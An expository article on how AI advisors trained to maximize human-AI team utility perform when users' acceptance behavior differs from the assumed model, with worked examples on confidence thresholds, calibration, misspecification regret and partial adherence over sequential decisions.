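# How AI Advisors Trained for Human-AI Teams Perform When Users Do Not Behave as Assumed

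## How an AI advisor is trained for a team, and what it assumes about its user

An AI advisor is a system that recommends a decision to a person, who then makes it. Doctors consult such systems about diagnostic tests, judges about pretrial release, and banks about loans. The person often makes the final decision even where the AI is more accurate. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to regulations and ethical principles that hold people accountable for consequential choices. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a repeating cycle in which an input arrives, the AI suggests an action, the person decides, and the environment returns a reward that depends on the decision and on the time or other resources it took.

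Most developers train the AI as though it would act alone. They produce a standard advisor by adjusting the AI until its predictions match the known outcomes of past cases as often as possible. A team-trained advisor is instead trained to maximize team utility, which is the value of the final human decision minus a penalty for the human's effort. Calculating team utility requires a person's decision and effort, but a typical training run doesn't include a person, so the designer uses a rule to represent one.

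In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) distinguish standard training from team training by what each minimizes. Standard training minimizes the average of ℓ(m(x), y), where x is a case, m(x) the AI's recommendation, y the right answer and ℓ the loss from a mismatch. Team training minimizes the average of ℓ(f(x, m(x), h(x)), y), where h(x) is the person's own judgment and f combines these into a final decision. (Their loss counts only errors, but effort can be added in the same way.) The function f is the behavior model, the assumed rule by which a user turns advice into a decision. If real users follow a different rule, f is misspecified, and the AI has been optimized for behavior they don't show. How much this harms the team's performance depends on what f contains.

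### Accept or solve

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) concludes "not necessarily", whereas the preprint had said "No". In its model of user behavior, the user can either accept the AI's recommendation as it stands or ignore it and solve the task personally, which takes λ in time or mental effort. A right decision earns 1, and a wrong one incurs a penalty β of at least 1.

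| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let q be the advisor's stated confidence, meaning the probability it attaches to its own recommendation, and let a be the user's accuracy when solving. A user who believes q expects accepting to yield

q − (1 − q)β = (1 + β)q − β.

Solving yields on average

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

A rational user accepts when accepting yields at least as much. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves a simple rule: accept if and only if q ≥ c, where

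c = a − λ/(1 + β).

For a user who never errs (a = 1), with an effort cost of half a unit (λ = 0.5) and a penalty of one unit (β = 1), the threshold is c = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At a stated confidence of 0.8, accepting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and solving is worth 0.5, so the user accepts. At 0.7, accepting is worth 0.4, so the user does the work. A larger penalty raises the threshold (β = 5 gives about 0.92), and lower user accuracy reduces it (a = 0.8 gives 0.55).

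The user in this example is fully informed and rational, yet still adopts advice that may be wrong a quarter of the time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use the same model with a general reward γ for a right decision, which makes the threshold a − λ/(γ + β). They treat the gap between a and the threshold as a structural cause of overreliance, because even such a user accepts advice from a less accurate AI when checking is not worth the effort. The gap closes only when λ is zero. The user is acting correctly as measured by team utility, which subtracts effort, but a hospital that counts only missed diagnoses would consider this a fault.

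### What the objective rewards

Putting the acceptance rule into the payoffs gives the expected team utility of a single case, which Bansal and colleagues call ψ. Write r for the probability that the advisor assigned to the answer that turned out to be right. Then

ψ = (1 + β)r − β, if the stated confidence is at least c;

ψ = (1 + β)a − β − λ, otherwise.

The goal of training is to find the advisor with the highest average ψ over the past cases. With the numbers above, ψ is 2r − 1 when the user accepts and 0.5 when the user solves. An advisor that makes a confident mistake, giving the right answer a probability of only 0.05, scores −0.9 on that case, far below the 0.5 it would get if the user solved it.

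The second line does not depend on the advisor. Below the threshold the user works alone, so the team gains nothing even if the ignored recommendation was right. The standard and team objectives would not conflict for an AI flexible enough to be right everywhere, but real models are less flexible. A linear classifier, for example, has to separate two classes with a straight line, and tilting the line to make one group of cases clear-cut can put another group on the wrong side. Under the standard objective, the tilt is not worthwhile if it lowers total accuracy. Under the team objective, it is worthwhile if the clear-cut group rises above the threshold and the misclassified group lies below it.

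An invented batch of 100 cases shows the size such an exchange can have, with a, λ and β as before.

| | Standard advisor | Team-trained advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cases above the threshold (of these, right) | 50 (48) | 70 (66) |
| Cases below the threshold (of these, right) | 50 (37) | 30 (15) |
| Advisor's own accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| Team utility per case | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For the standard advisor the sum is 48 − 2 + 50 × 0.5 = 71, and for the team-trained one 66 − 4 + 30 × 0.5 = 77. The team-trained advisor is no better than a coin on the 30 cases it leaves to the user. It earns its keep by sparing the user 20 rounds of work at the price of two more accepted errors. (The table counts actual payoffs of 1 and −1, which Bansal and colleagues call empirical team utility; ψ puts the advisor's probabilities in their place.)

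The constant stretch of ψ also makes training harder, because learning algorithms look for small adjustments that improve the score, and there are none where the score is flat. Bansal and colleagues therefore started from a standard advisor they had already trained, and measured in simulations what the new objective added.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The user in this model always accepts advice when confidence is above the threshold and never when it is below, so they would accept at 0.76 but not at 0.74. Bansal and colleagues suggest one way to relax this assumption, which is to model a user who accepts with some probability below 1 even when confidence is high. People who follow advice only part of the time raise further problems when decisions come in sequence.

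The advisor is trained on the assumption that the user's accuracy when solving a case is the same number, a, for every case. Strictly, a is the user's accuracy on the cases they end up solving, and training changes which cases those are. An advisor that takes over the easy cases leaves the user with harder ones, on which their accuracy may well be lower than a.

The user is also rational, in the sense of comparing two expected values and taking the larger, which Amin, Yin and Khanna count as a strong assumption. And the user takes the stated confidence at face value. That makes sense only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence equals the frequency with which it is right. Of all the recommendations issued at 0.8, four in five should be correct. In symbols,

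P(recommendation right | stated confidence = q) = q, for every q.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives the equivalent condition for a yes-or-no outcome Y: P(Y = 1 | confidence = b) = b, where b is the probability the AI assigns to "yes".

Bansal and colleagues regard their objective as an incentive for calibrated confidence, but it can favor overstatement when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the recommendation is right 80% of the time for some type of case. Accepting it is then worth 0.6 on average to the modeled user, compared with 0.5 for handling the case without it. But the objective scores an honest confidence of 0.8 at 0.6 when the recommendation is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, which averages only 0.36. An overstated confidence of 1.0 averages 0.6, so it scores better than either honest confidence or leaving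 the case to the user. The overstatement does not harm the modeled user, whose threshold for accepting is 0.75, because the true confidence of 0.8 already justifies accepting. A user with a penalty of 4 for mistakes has a threshold of 0.9 and should check the case, but sees a confidence of 1.0 and accepts, so the wrong assumption about the penalty also leads to misplaced trust.

Perfect calibration is also not enough when the user knows something the AI does not. If the user looks only at the AI's confidence, the best rule is to act when it is above a threshold. But a doctor has also seen the patient and has her own level of confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider users who are at least sensible enough that higher confidence, their own or the AI's, never makes them less inclined to act. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated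 and every such user still falls short of the best achievable result. This can happen because calibration holds on average over the doctor's own levels of confidence. Among patients about whom the doctor is equally confident, a higher score from the AI can go with a lower chance of illness.

Bansal and colleagues do not recommend that people behave like the user they assume. They warn in their ethical statement that this policy could be dangerous in real settings, because a person who stops deliberating whenever the AI's confidence is high will miss failures that arise when circumstances change.

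### Four ways for the behavior model to be wrong

In the mildest case, users do follow a confidence threshold, but the training objective has the wrong value for it. For example, suppose a pharmacist checks automated dosage suggestions, and the designer sets λ, the burden of checking, at 0.5 after observing quiet mornings. On evenings with a queue, the burden rises to 0.8, and the threshold for accepting a suggestion unchecked falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The pharmacist now accepts suggestions with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.75 without checking them, although training did not reward accuracy in that range. Because the objective concentrates the advisor's errors where the user is supposed to check, a user who accepts too readily encounters more errors than if they were spread at random.

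If the assumed rule has the wrong form, no values of a, λ and β will describe the user. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers, who may learn to override the Autopilot based on the road, sun glare and weather, regardless of the system's confidence. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) lists several other habits. Some users accept everything. Others accept confident advice but otherwise solve the case themselves before reviewing the advice, and they may apply a stricter confidence threshold to a negative reading than to a positive one. In a rule that Amin, Yin and Khanna take from earlier work, the threshold applies to the user's own confidence instead of the AI's. Many people blend the advice with their own view instead of simply accepting it or solving the case themselves. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026)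 analyze an error in this blending, in which a physician who has read a test result counts it twice because they do not realize that the AI's recommendation already reflects it.

A designer who correctly assumes the form of each user's decision rule can still mispredict what users will do by treating them all as one. Suppose one loan officer accepts advice when the AI's confidence is at least 0.55, and another only when it is at least 0.95. A model that uses their average threshold of 0.75 predicts that both will accept a recommendation at 0.8 and that neither will accept one at 0.6, but in both cases only the first officer accepts. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) argues that willingness to take contradicting advice varies by person and by case, depending on the AI's confidence and on the person's own confidence, which may be misjudged. It proposes using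 data to estimate each expert's probability of accepting advice, rather than assuming it. This requires records of each expert.

User behavior is hardest to handle when it changes in response to the advisor, because improving the AI then also changes the user. Weather apps are an example, which Noti and colleagues use to make a related point. Many apps show humidity, which people can interpret, instead of the dew point, which better captures how uncomfortable the air feels. Always showing humidity suits users as they are now but keeps them from learning to read the dew point. A designer who wants to plan for such learning must estimate what users currently believe and how fast they learn, and can be wrong about both.

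Amin, Yin and Khanna model users who react more quickly. These users keep their own judgment when they feel sure, and when unsure they follow the AI with probability 1 − D, where D is the AI's rate of disagreement with them on cases where they felt sure. If the AI contradicts them on 10% of those cases, they follow it with 90% probability when unsure. Any retraining that changes D also changes the behavior of the users for whom the advisor was optimal. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) identifies the same mathematical difficulty: whenever the AI's policy changes, the human's mental model has to update, which changes the training target.

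Some developers train an advisor on live users' responses instead of specifying a model of user behavior. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes this approach for code suggestions in the programming editor Cursor. In its simplified account, a suggestion receives a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing receives 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The training method requires data from the current model, so the developers release each new version to users and collect new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours a round. The training data therefore soon reflects changes in user behavior. However, the reward differs from team utility because it does not measure whether the accepted code was right.

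### Misspecification regret

Putting a price on a wrong behavior model requires a point of comparison. Decision theory supplies one in the notion of regret, which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines as the welfare that the best action would yield in the true state of the world, minus the welfare that the chosen action yields there. Here the action is the choice of an advisor and the unknown state is the behavior of the users. Let U(g, f) be the average team utility of advisor g among users who follow rule f, and let g\*(f) be the advisor that maximizes it. A designer who trains for rule f′ while users follow f incurs the misspecification regret

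R(f′, f) = U(g\*(f), f) − U(g\*(f′), f).

This quantity is the team utility lost by training for the wrong behavior model instead of the right one. It is never negative and is zero when f′ = f.

If the two invented advisors above are the only ones available and users accept everything, the standard advisor yields 85 − 15 = 70 points over the 100 cases and the team-trained one yields 81 − 19 = 62. Training for the threshold user therefore has a regret of 0.08 per case. Training for users who accept everything when they actually apply the threshold has a regret of 0.77 − 0.71 = 0.06 per case. If users solve every case themselves, both advisors yield 0.50 per case. Team utility is then at its lowest, but regret is zero because choosing the other advisor would not have helped.

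## What a wrong user model costs on a single decision

How much a designer loses by misjudging users depends on what the designer got wrong. For a single accept-or-solve decision, the payoffs are simple enough to work this out by hand. Let t be the advisor's true accuracy on cases with a given stated confidence q, so that t = q if the advisor is calibrated. The threshold c = a − λ/(1 + β) is the accuracy at which accepting and solving are worth the same, so accepting such a case instead of solving it changes team utility by

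(1 + β)(t − c).

Write S for the team utility of a user who solves every case, and G(g) for the average of this expression over all cases, counting zero for any case below the threshold. With the assumed user, advisor g then yields

U(g) = S + G(g).

S is the same for every advisor, so the best advisor is the one with the largest G.

A designer can therefore be wrong about a, λ and β individually and still choose the right advisor, as long as the errors don't change the threshold c. If the true values are a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. A designer who believes a = 0.9 and λ = 0.3 but has β right gets the same threshold, as does one who believes a = 1, λ = 1 and β = 3. The second designer expects gains twice as large as the real ones, but ranks the advisors in the same order.

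### Users who accept only some of the time

Suppose users solve everything below the threshold, as assumed, but accept only with probability p above it. Each gain from accepting then arrives with probability p, and team utility becomes

U(g) = S + pG(g).

Every advisor's gain shrinks by the same factor, p, so the advisor with the largest G is still the best. A designer who assumed p = 1 has zero misspecification regret, even if users ignore half of the good advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, reach the same conclusion for a person who follows all of an algorithm's advice with a fixed probability and otherwise sticks to their usual practice throughout. The expected return is a weighted average of the two returns, so the best advice does not depend on the weight.

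Bansal and colleagues propose estimating p, the probability that the user accepts the advice, from historical data. The designer needs this estimate to decide whether to deploy an advisor at all, but not to choose between advisors. For example, an advisor that adds 0.2 per case under full acceptance and costs 0.12 per case to run is worth deploying at p = 0.8, where it adds 0.16, but not at p = 0.5, where it adds 0.10.

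The result depends on p being the same for every case, which is doubtful. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people followed AI recommendations less often when they were highly confident in their own judgment. Even with an AI accuracy of 80%, these people accepted only 29.8% of recommendations. If acceptance varies in this way, each case's gain has to be multiplied by its own acceptance rate, which can change which advisor ranks higher. Suppose that, in a hundred cases, one advisor produces a gain of 0.4 on each of 20 cases and another produces a gain of 0.3 on each of 30 different cases. The gains total 8 for the first advisor and 9 for the second, so the second ranks higher if acceptance is uniform. But if users feel sure of themselves on the second advisor's 30 cases and accept 30% of the time there, against 90% on the first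 advisor's 20, the totals become 7.2 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

The result also fails if users sometimes accept advice below the threshold. Let p₁ be the probability of accepting above it and p₀ the probability of accepting below it, and let A(g) be the advisor's overall accuracy. Collecting terms gives

U(g) = S + (p₁ − p₀)G(g) + p₀(1 + β)(A(g) − c).

The first variable term is the team objective and the second is plain accuracy. When p₀ = 0, only the team objective matters. When p₀ = p₁, the user ignores confidence, the team objective drops out, and the standard advisor, which has no team training, is best. Under-acceptance at a constant rate therefore doesn't change which advisor is best, while over-acceptance moves the best choice toward the standard advisor.

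### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose users do apply a threshold, but at c + Δ instead of c. If the advisor is calibrated, this shift can make their decisions worse but not better. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, for any decision task, the best way to act on calibrated predictions is to treat them as the true probabilities, which here means accepting at c.

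A user whose threshold is too high solves the cases between c and c + Δ, all of which were worth accepting. With a calibrated advisor, a case at confidence q costs the team (1 + β)(q − c). This is zero at the lower edge of the band and (1 + β)Δ at the upper edge, so it averages (1 + β)Δ/2. If ρ is the density of cases near the threshold, the band contains a share ρΔ of all cases. Multiplying the two gives

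loss ≈ (1 + β)ρΔ²/2.

With β = 1, ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, a tenth of the cases fall in the band and lose 0.1 each on average, so the average loss across all cases is 0.01. The loss grows with the square of Δ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss to 0.04. A threshold that is too low by the same amount causes the same loss, because the user then accepts cases just below c that were worth solving.

If the designer is choosing among calibrated advisors, the formula also gives an upper bound on misspecification regret. Moving the threshold away from c cannot raise the team utility of any calibrated advisor, so none does better with the real users than the team-trained advisor did with the assumed users. With the real users, the team-trained advisor's utility is lower than that only by the loss above.

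So far, only the users' behavior has varied, with the payoffs fixed. A mistake about the payoffs can cause a larger loss, because the loss is multiplied by 1 + β. Suppose the designer and users all take the penalty for an error to be 1, and the users accept at 0.75, but the real penalty is 5, for which the right threshold is about 0.92. With ρ = 1, the loss is 6 × 0.167²/2, or about 0.083 per case. Bansal and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that a designer who follows their method but underestimates the penalties can still cause serious mistakes.

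Without calibration the square disappears. Suppose the advisor is underconfident near the threshold, so that its true accuracy is q + b. Every case in the band then loses an extra (1 + β)b, and the total is

loss ≈ (1 + β)ρ(bΔ + Δ²/2).

For b = 0.1 and the earlier numbers, the loss is 0.03, compared with 0.01 when the advisor is calibrated. The difference is proportionally larger for small errors, where the linear term in Δ dominates. At Δ = 0.01, the loss is 0.0021, compared with 0.0001 with calibration. If the advisor is overconfident by the same amount (b = −0.1), a threshold that is 0.1 too high makes the team better off by 0.01, because the user's caution partly corrects the advisor's overstatement.

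Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, apply this to choosing a decision threshold. In their example, the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one, so with calibrated predictions a doctor should treat at a risk above 0.05. If the predictor may be somewhat off, the doctor should arguably also treat a patient with a predicted risk of 0.04, since an underestimate would be far more harmful than an overestimate. They derive the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret for a given amount of miscalibration, and find that it differs from the usual one when one kind of error is sufficiently more harmful than the other. So a user who deviates from c with an uncalibrated advisor is not necessarily making a mistake.

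A user with the right threshold c chooses wrongly only if c lies between the stated confidence q and the true accuracy t. The loss in that case is (1 + β)|t − c|, which cannot exceed (1 + β)|t − q|, so the average loss over all cases is at most 1 + β times the average calibration error. Hu and Wu (2024) show in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that, among all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss in the worst task lies between the square of the average calibration error and twice that error. For a particular task, the loss can be zero. In their example, a forecast gives a 40% chance of rain on days when the real chance is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The average error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more makes the right choice every day, because the forecast is always on the same side of 50% as the real chance.

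That suggests checking how many cases lie near the threshold before worrying about its exact value. But the reassuring quadratic formula holds only if the advisor's confidence is calibrated, and team training does not guarantee this because its objective can reward overstated confidence.

### Two calibrated advisors and three kinds of user

In the invented batch of 100 cases, users who accept everything reversed the ranking of the two advisors. A second pair of advisors can show how many such users it takes to reverse the ranking. Take a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1 again, so the threshold is 0.75, solving is worth 0.5 and accepting is worth 2q − 1. The standard advisor states a confidence of 0.9 on 60% of cases and 0.7 on the other 40%. The team-trained advisor states 0.93 on 70% and 0.5 on the other 30%. Both are calibrated, so their accuracies are 82% and 80.1%.

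| Users | Standard advisor | Team-trained advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the threshold | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 | 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.752 |
| Accept everything | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.602 |
| Accept nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The team-trained advisor is ahead by 0.072 with the assumed users. It is behind by 0.038 with users who accept everything, which is the misspecification regret of having trained for the threshold. If a share m of users accept everything and the rest apply the threshold, the standard advisor yields 0.68 − 0.04m and the team-trained one 0.752 − 0.15m. The two are equal at m = 0.072/0.11, so the standard advisor is better once more than about 65% of users accept everything. Users who accept nothing pull both advisors toward 0.5 but don't change which is better. With them included, the standard advisor is better when users who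 accept everything outnumber those who apply the threshold by more than about 1.9 to 1.

The flip point also applies to individual users. By the formula with p₀ and p₁, a user who accepts low-confidence advice more than about 65% as often as high-confidence advice is better off with the standard advisor.

A misplaced threshold lowers team utility less with the team-trained advisor than with the standard one. If users accept at 0.65, they also accept the standard advisor's cases at 0.7, and its team utility drops to 0.64. If they require 0.92, they solve all of its cases themselves, and its team utility drops to 0.5. The team-trained advisor's utility stays at 0.752 in both situations because it has no cases with confidence between 0.5 and 0.93. For calibrated advisors, the objective tends to be higher when confidence is spread away from the threshold. A case at 0.75 yields a utility of 0.5,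 but splitting such cases equally into ones at 0.65 and ones at 0.85 raises the average to 0.6.

In the Bayesian framework of Amin and colleagues, the benefit a person gets from an AI equals the benefit an ideal user would get minus a penalty for using it badly. In this example, measured against working alone, the standard advisor offers an ideal user 0.18, and accepting everything incurs a penalty of 0.04. The team-trained advisor offers 0.252, with a penalty of 0.15. Amin and colleagues note that an AI with more to offer can also be more severely misused, and that the penalty can exceed the benefit. That would happen here with an advisor whose accuracy is 0.95 on half its cases and 0.5 on the other half. The assumed user would get 0.70, but a user who accepts everything would get 0.45, which is worse than having no AI.

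*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar reversal for users who combine an AI's answer with their own by weighing the two confidences. It calculates that a less accurate AI can make the better team if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. But when the AI is so much better than the person that the person should always defer, only the AI's accuracy matters. The accept-everything users in the table also always defer, but they lose utility by doing so. The advisors rank the same way in both cases because neither group uses the confidence to decide.

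### A bound that holds for any two behavior models

These calculations all rely on the accept-or-solve payoffs. A cruder result needs no assumption about how users behave. Suppose that switching from the assumed rule f′ to the real rule f changes the team utility of every advisor by at most ε. Let g′ be the advisor trained for f′ and g the best advisor for f. Then

U(g, f) ≤ U(g, f′) + ε ≤ U(g′, f′) + ε ≤ U(g′, f) + 2ε.

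The first and last steps use the definition of ε, and the middle step holds because g′ is the best advisor under f′. So misspecification regret is at most 2ε.

Without further information, the bound cannot be improved. If two advisors both score 0.6 under the assumed rule, and real users raise one to 0.65 and lower the other to 0.55, then ε is 0.05 and a designer who chose the second advisor loses 0.10, which equals the bound. More often, the bound is far too pessimistic. For the two advisors in the table, users who accept everything change team utility by up to 0.15, so the bound is 0.30, but the actual regret is 0.038. With users who accept with probability 0.5 above the threshold, the bound is 0.252 and the actual regret is zero. The bound is loose because ε includes changes that affect all advisors alike, which cannot alter the choice between them. When users accept everything, team utility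 falls by 0.15 with the team-trained advisor and by 0.04 with the other. The team-trained advisor therefore loses 0.11 relative to the other, and since it started 0.072 ahead, it ends 0.038 behind.

The bound is useful when ε is small compared with the best advisor's lead. An advisor that leads every alternative by more than 2ε under the assumed rule is also the best one under the real rule. With a lead of 0.072, ε must be below 0.036, so the bound guarantees the ranking only while fewer than 24% of users accept everything. The ranking actually holds until that share reaches 65%.

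*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) proves a version of this bound for predictions that influence the behavior they predict. A designer fits a model of how people respond, then picks the predictor that is best under that model. The result falls short of the best possible by at most twice the sum of two errors. The first is the largest gap, over all predictors, between the real risk and the risk under the best-fitting model. The second comes from estimating the model on limited data, and only this one shrinks as data accumulates. If a share p of the population behaves arbitrarily and the model is right about the rest, the first error contributes at most 4Bp to the bound, where B is the largest possible loss. The payoffs in the accept-or-solve example stay within 1.5 of zero, so if 10% of users were unpredictable, this limit would be 0.6. That is more than twice the 0.252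 that the better advisor adds, so the bound doesn't help in choosing an advisor.

A developer with few users to learn from may do better with a flawed model of their behavior than with none. Methods that learn by trying out predictors, without modeling people's responses, avoid misspecification but can need exponentially more data as the predictor gets more complex. In the paper's simulations, the model-based method's error quickly fell to a level that depended on how wrong the model was, while a derivative-free method, which used no such model, improved slowly.

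*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis by bounding how far the chosen predictor itself is from the ideal one. The bound requires a strongly convex risk function, one that curves upward everywhere. Team utility probably doesn't meet this condition, because it is flat wherever the user solves the case alone.

### What carries over from reward inference

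The most developed research on wrong models of people concerns reward inference, in which an AI infers a person's wants from their actions. The AI has to assume something about how wants lead to actions, usually that people choose better options more often, but not always. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate this assumption has to be.

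They first prove a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This human is contrived, because they deviate from the model at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe. The second result excludes such cases by assuming that behavior varies smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error is then at most proportional to the average divergence between the real and assumed behavior.

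Their experiments support the second answer. They simulated people who underestimate randomness or overvalue immediate rewards in small grid mazes, and people who misjudge engine power in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small modeling errors led to small reward errors. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate them all. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play toward that policy, and the reward error fell as the model became more accurate. This is encouraging, but because the policy combines all 10 players, the experiment does not test how much people differ from one another.

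In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can have nearly identical numbers and still rank every course of action in opposite ways, for instance if both are tiny and one is the negative of the other. Using a measure based on these rankings, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much people discount the future, or about what people's actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their guarantees must cover every conceivable reward function, and they acknowledge that ruling some out in advance might avoid the problem. The theorems don't establish how often small mistakes do damage.

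Even by their measure, misjudging how noisy people's choices are is harmless, because the inferred reward still ranks everything correctly however large the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person who is noisier than assumed acts just like a person with the assumed noise and a proportionally smaller reward. The fixed-probability result for advisors is similar, since there too the mistake multiplies everything by the same factor and doesn't change the order.

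The alarming theorems about reward inference apply less directly to a single decision. In reward inference, the designer infers a hidden goal from behavior and may then pursue it in new surroundings, where small disagreements can grow. Hong and colleagues give this as their reason for not bounding performance. A designer who trains an advisor for a single decision knows the payoffs and calculates team utility from a model of user behavior. In the example above, if 1% of users depart from that model, Lin and Zrnic's bound limits the regret to 0.06, however those users behave.

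The backward problem returns if the designer estimates the payoffs from users' choices. Suppose a user never errs when solving, and the effort cost is 0.5, so the right threshold for accepting advice is 0.75. Out of misplaced trust, the user accepts at 0.6. A designer who assumes this user is rational concludes that the effort cost is 0.8, and counts every acceptance between 0.6 and 0.75 as a success when it loses the team up to 0.3. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), mistakes of this type did more harm than irrationality itself. Wrongly modeling people as noisily rational worsened the AI's inference by far more than the quality of inference varied among kinds of irrationality that the AI modeled correctly.

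## What partial adherence costs over a sequence of decisions

If a user accepts good advice with a fixed probability, every advisor's benefit on a single decision shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of advisors stays the same. This no longer holds when one decision affects the situation the user faces in the next. A doctor who starts a patient on a recommended drug but ignores the recommended follow-up may leave the patient worse off than if the doctor had ignored both recommendations. Whether the AI should recommend the drug therefore depends on how likely the doctor is to follow the later advice.

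Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (*Management Science*, January 2026) study this problem with Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a system that is in one of several states at each step. Each action yields a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its return is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by δᵗ, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

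The user already has a policy, their usual practice, and the AI recommends another. The adherence level θ is the probability that the user follows a recommendation instead of their usual practice. The policy they carry out is then a mixture:

policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice.

The designer looks for the recommendation that gives the highest return after this mixing. The return replaces team utility and has no separate term for effort, though the rewards could include one.

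The model doesn't specify why users deviate. They may distrust the algorithm or pursue a slightly different goal, and either appears random to the AI. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence varies randomly and independently from one step to the next, only average adherence matters. The model leaves out good judgment about when to deviate. A user who overrides the AI mainly when it is wrong does better than one who overrides it equally often at random, but both have the same adherence level θ.

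### Why half-followed advice can be worse than none

Their main example has five states. The user starts in State 1, makes two moves, and ends up permanently in State 4 or State 5.

| State | Reward per step | Usual practice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | go to 3 | go to 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | go to 5 | go to 4 |
| 3 | 0 | go to 4 | go to 5 |
| 4 | 1 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 0 | stay | stay |

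With δ = 0.5, reaching State 4 after two moves is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Under usual practice, the route is 1, 3, 4 and the return is 0.5. The recommended route (1, 2, 4) also collects 0.1 in State 2, which is worth 0.05 after discounting, so it returns 0.55.

A user who follows both recommendations reaches State 4, and so does a user who ignores both. A user who follows only one of them ends up in State 5 and earns nothing from then on. If they follow the first, they are in State 2, where their habit is to go to State 5. If they ignore the first, they are in State 3, where the advice is to go to State 5. The probability of following exactly one is 2θ(1 − θ), and the return is

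V(θ) = 0.05θ + 0.5[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

This is 0.55 at full adherence and 0.5 with no advice, but it falls to about 0.27 at θ = 0.475. The advice does more harm than good unless users follow it more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest viewing State 2 as a newly introduced treatment that practitioners are not used to prescribing. Their usual practice can be poor in that state without anyone having noticed, because it never led to that state.

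Part of this loss is easy to avoid. The advice to go from State 3 to State 5 is bad, and it counts as optimal only because a fully adherent user never reaches State 3. If the AI recommends State 4 instead, the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), which is about 0.40 at θ = 0.475, and the misspecification regret of assuming full adherence falls from 0.23 to 0.10. A designer can get this better advice by choosing the best action in every state, including those the plan never visits, or by assuming an adherence level of 0.99 instead of 1. The remaining loss comes from the user's own habit in State 2, so better advice in State 3 can't remove it.

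The loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any number M, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove there is a decision process in which the policy that is optimal at full adherence, when followed at that level, returns at least M less than usual practice. The proof uses the same five states and lets δ approach 1, so that a permanent mistake loses more and more reward while the 0.1 collected in State 2 stays the same. At δ = 0.99, usual practice returns about 98. Following the advice every time adds 0.1, but following it 99% of the time subtracts 1.8, and following it half the time subtracts 49. The theorem still holds with the better advice in State 3, although the loss at half adherence falls to about 24.

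The loss is arbitrarily large only in absolute terms, though. In this example, the total return grows as fast as the loss, and the share lost is never more than half. The theorem also relies on a different decision process for each M and θ, so it shows that large losses are possible but not how common they are.

The pattern of a user's decisions to follow or ignore advice matters as much as how often they follow it. Suppose that 47.5% of doctors follow every recommendation and the rest follow none. Each doctor then carries out either the recommended plan or their own in full, and the average return is 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.475, or about 0.52. If instead every doctor follows each recommendation with a probability of 47.5%, the average is 0.27. The two groups look the same in an override log that records only the overall rate. For the all-or-nothing group, the best recommendation is still the one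 that is best under full adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open what to recommend when users' random choices are linked over time in other ways, for example when a user decides at random, once for each state, whether to follow the advice there and never changes that decision.

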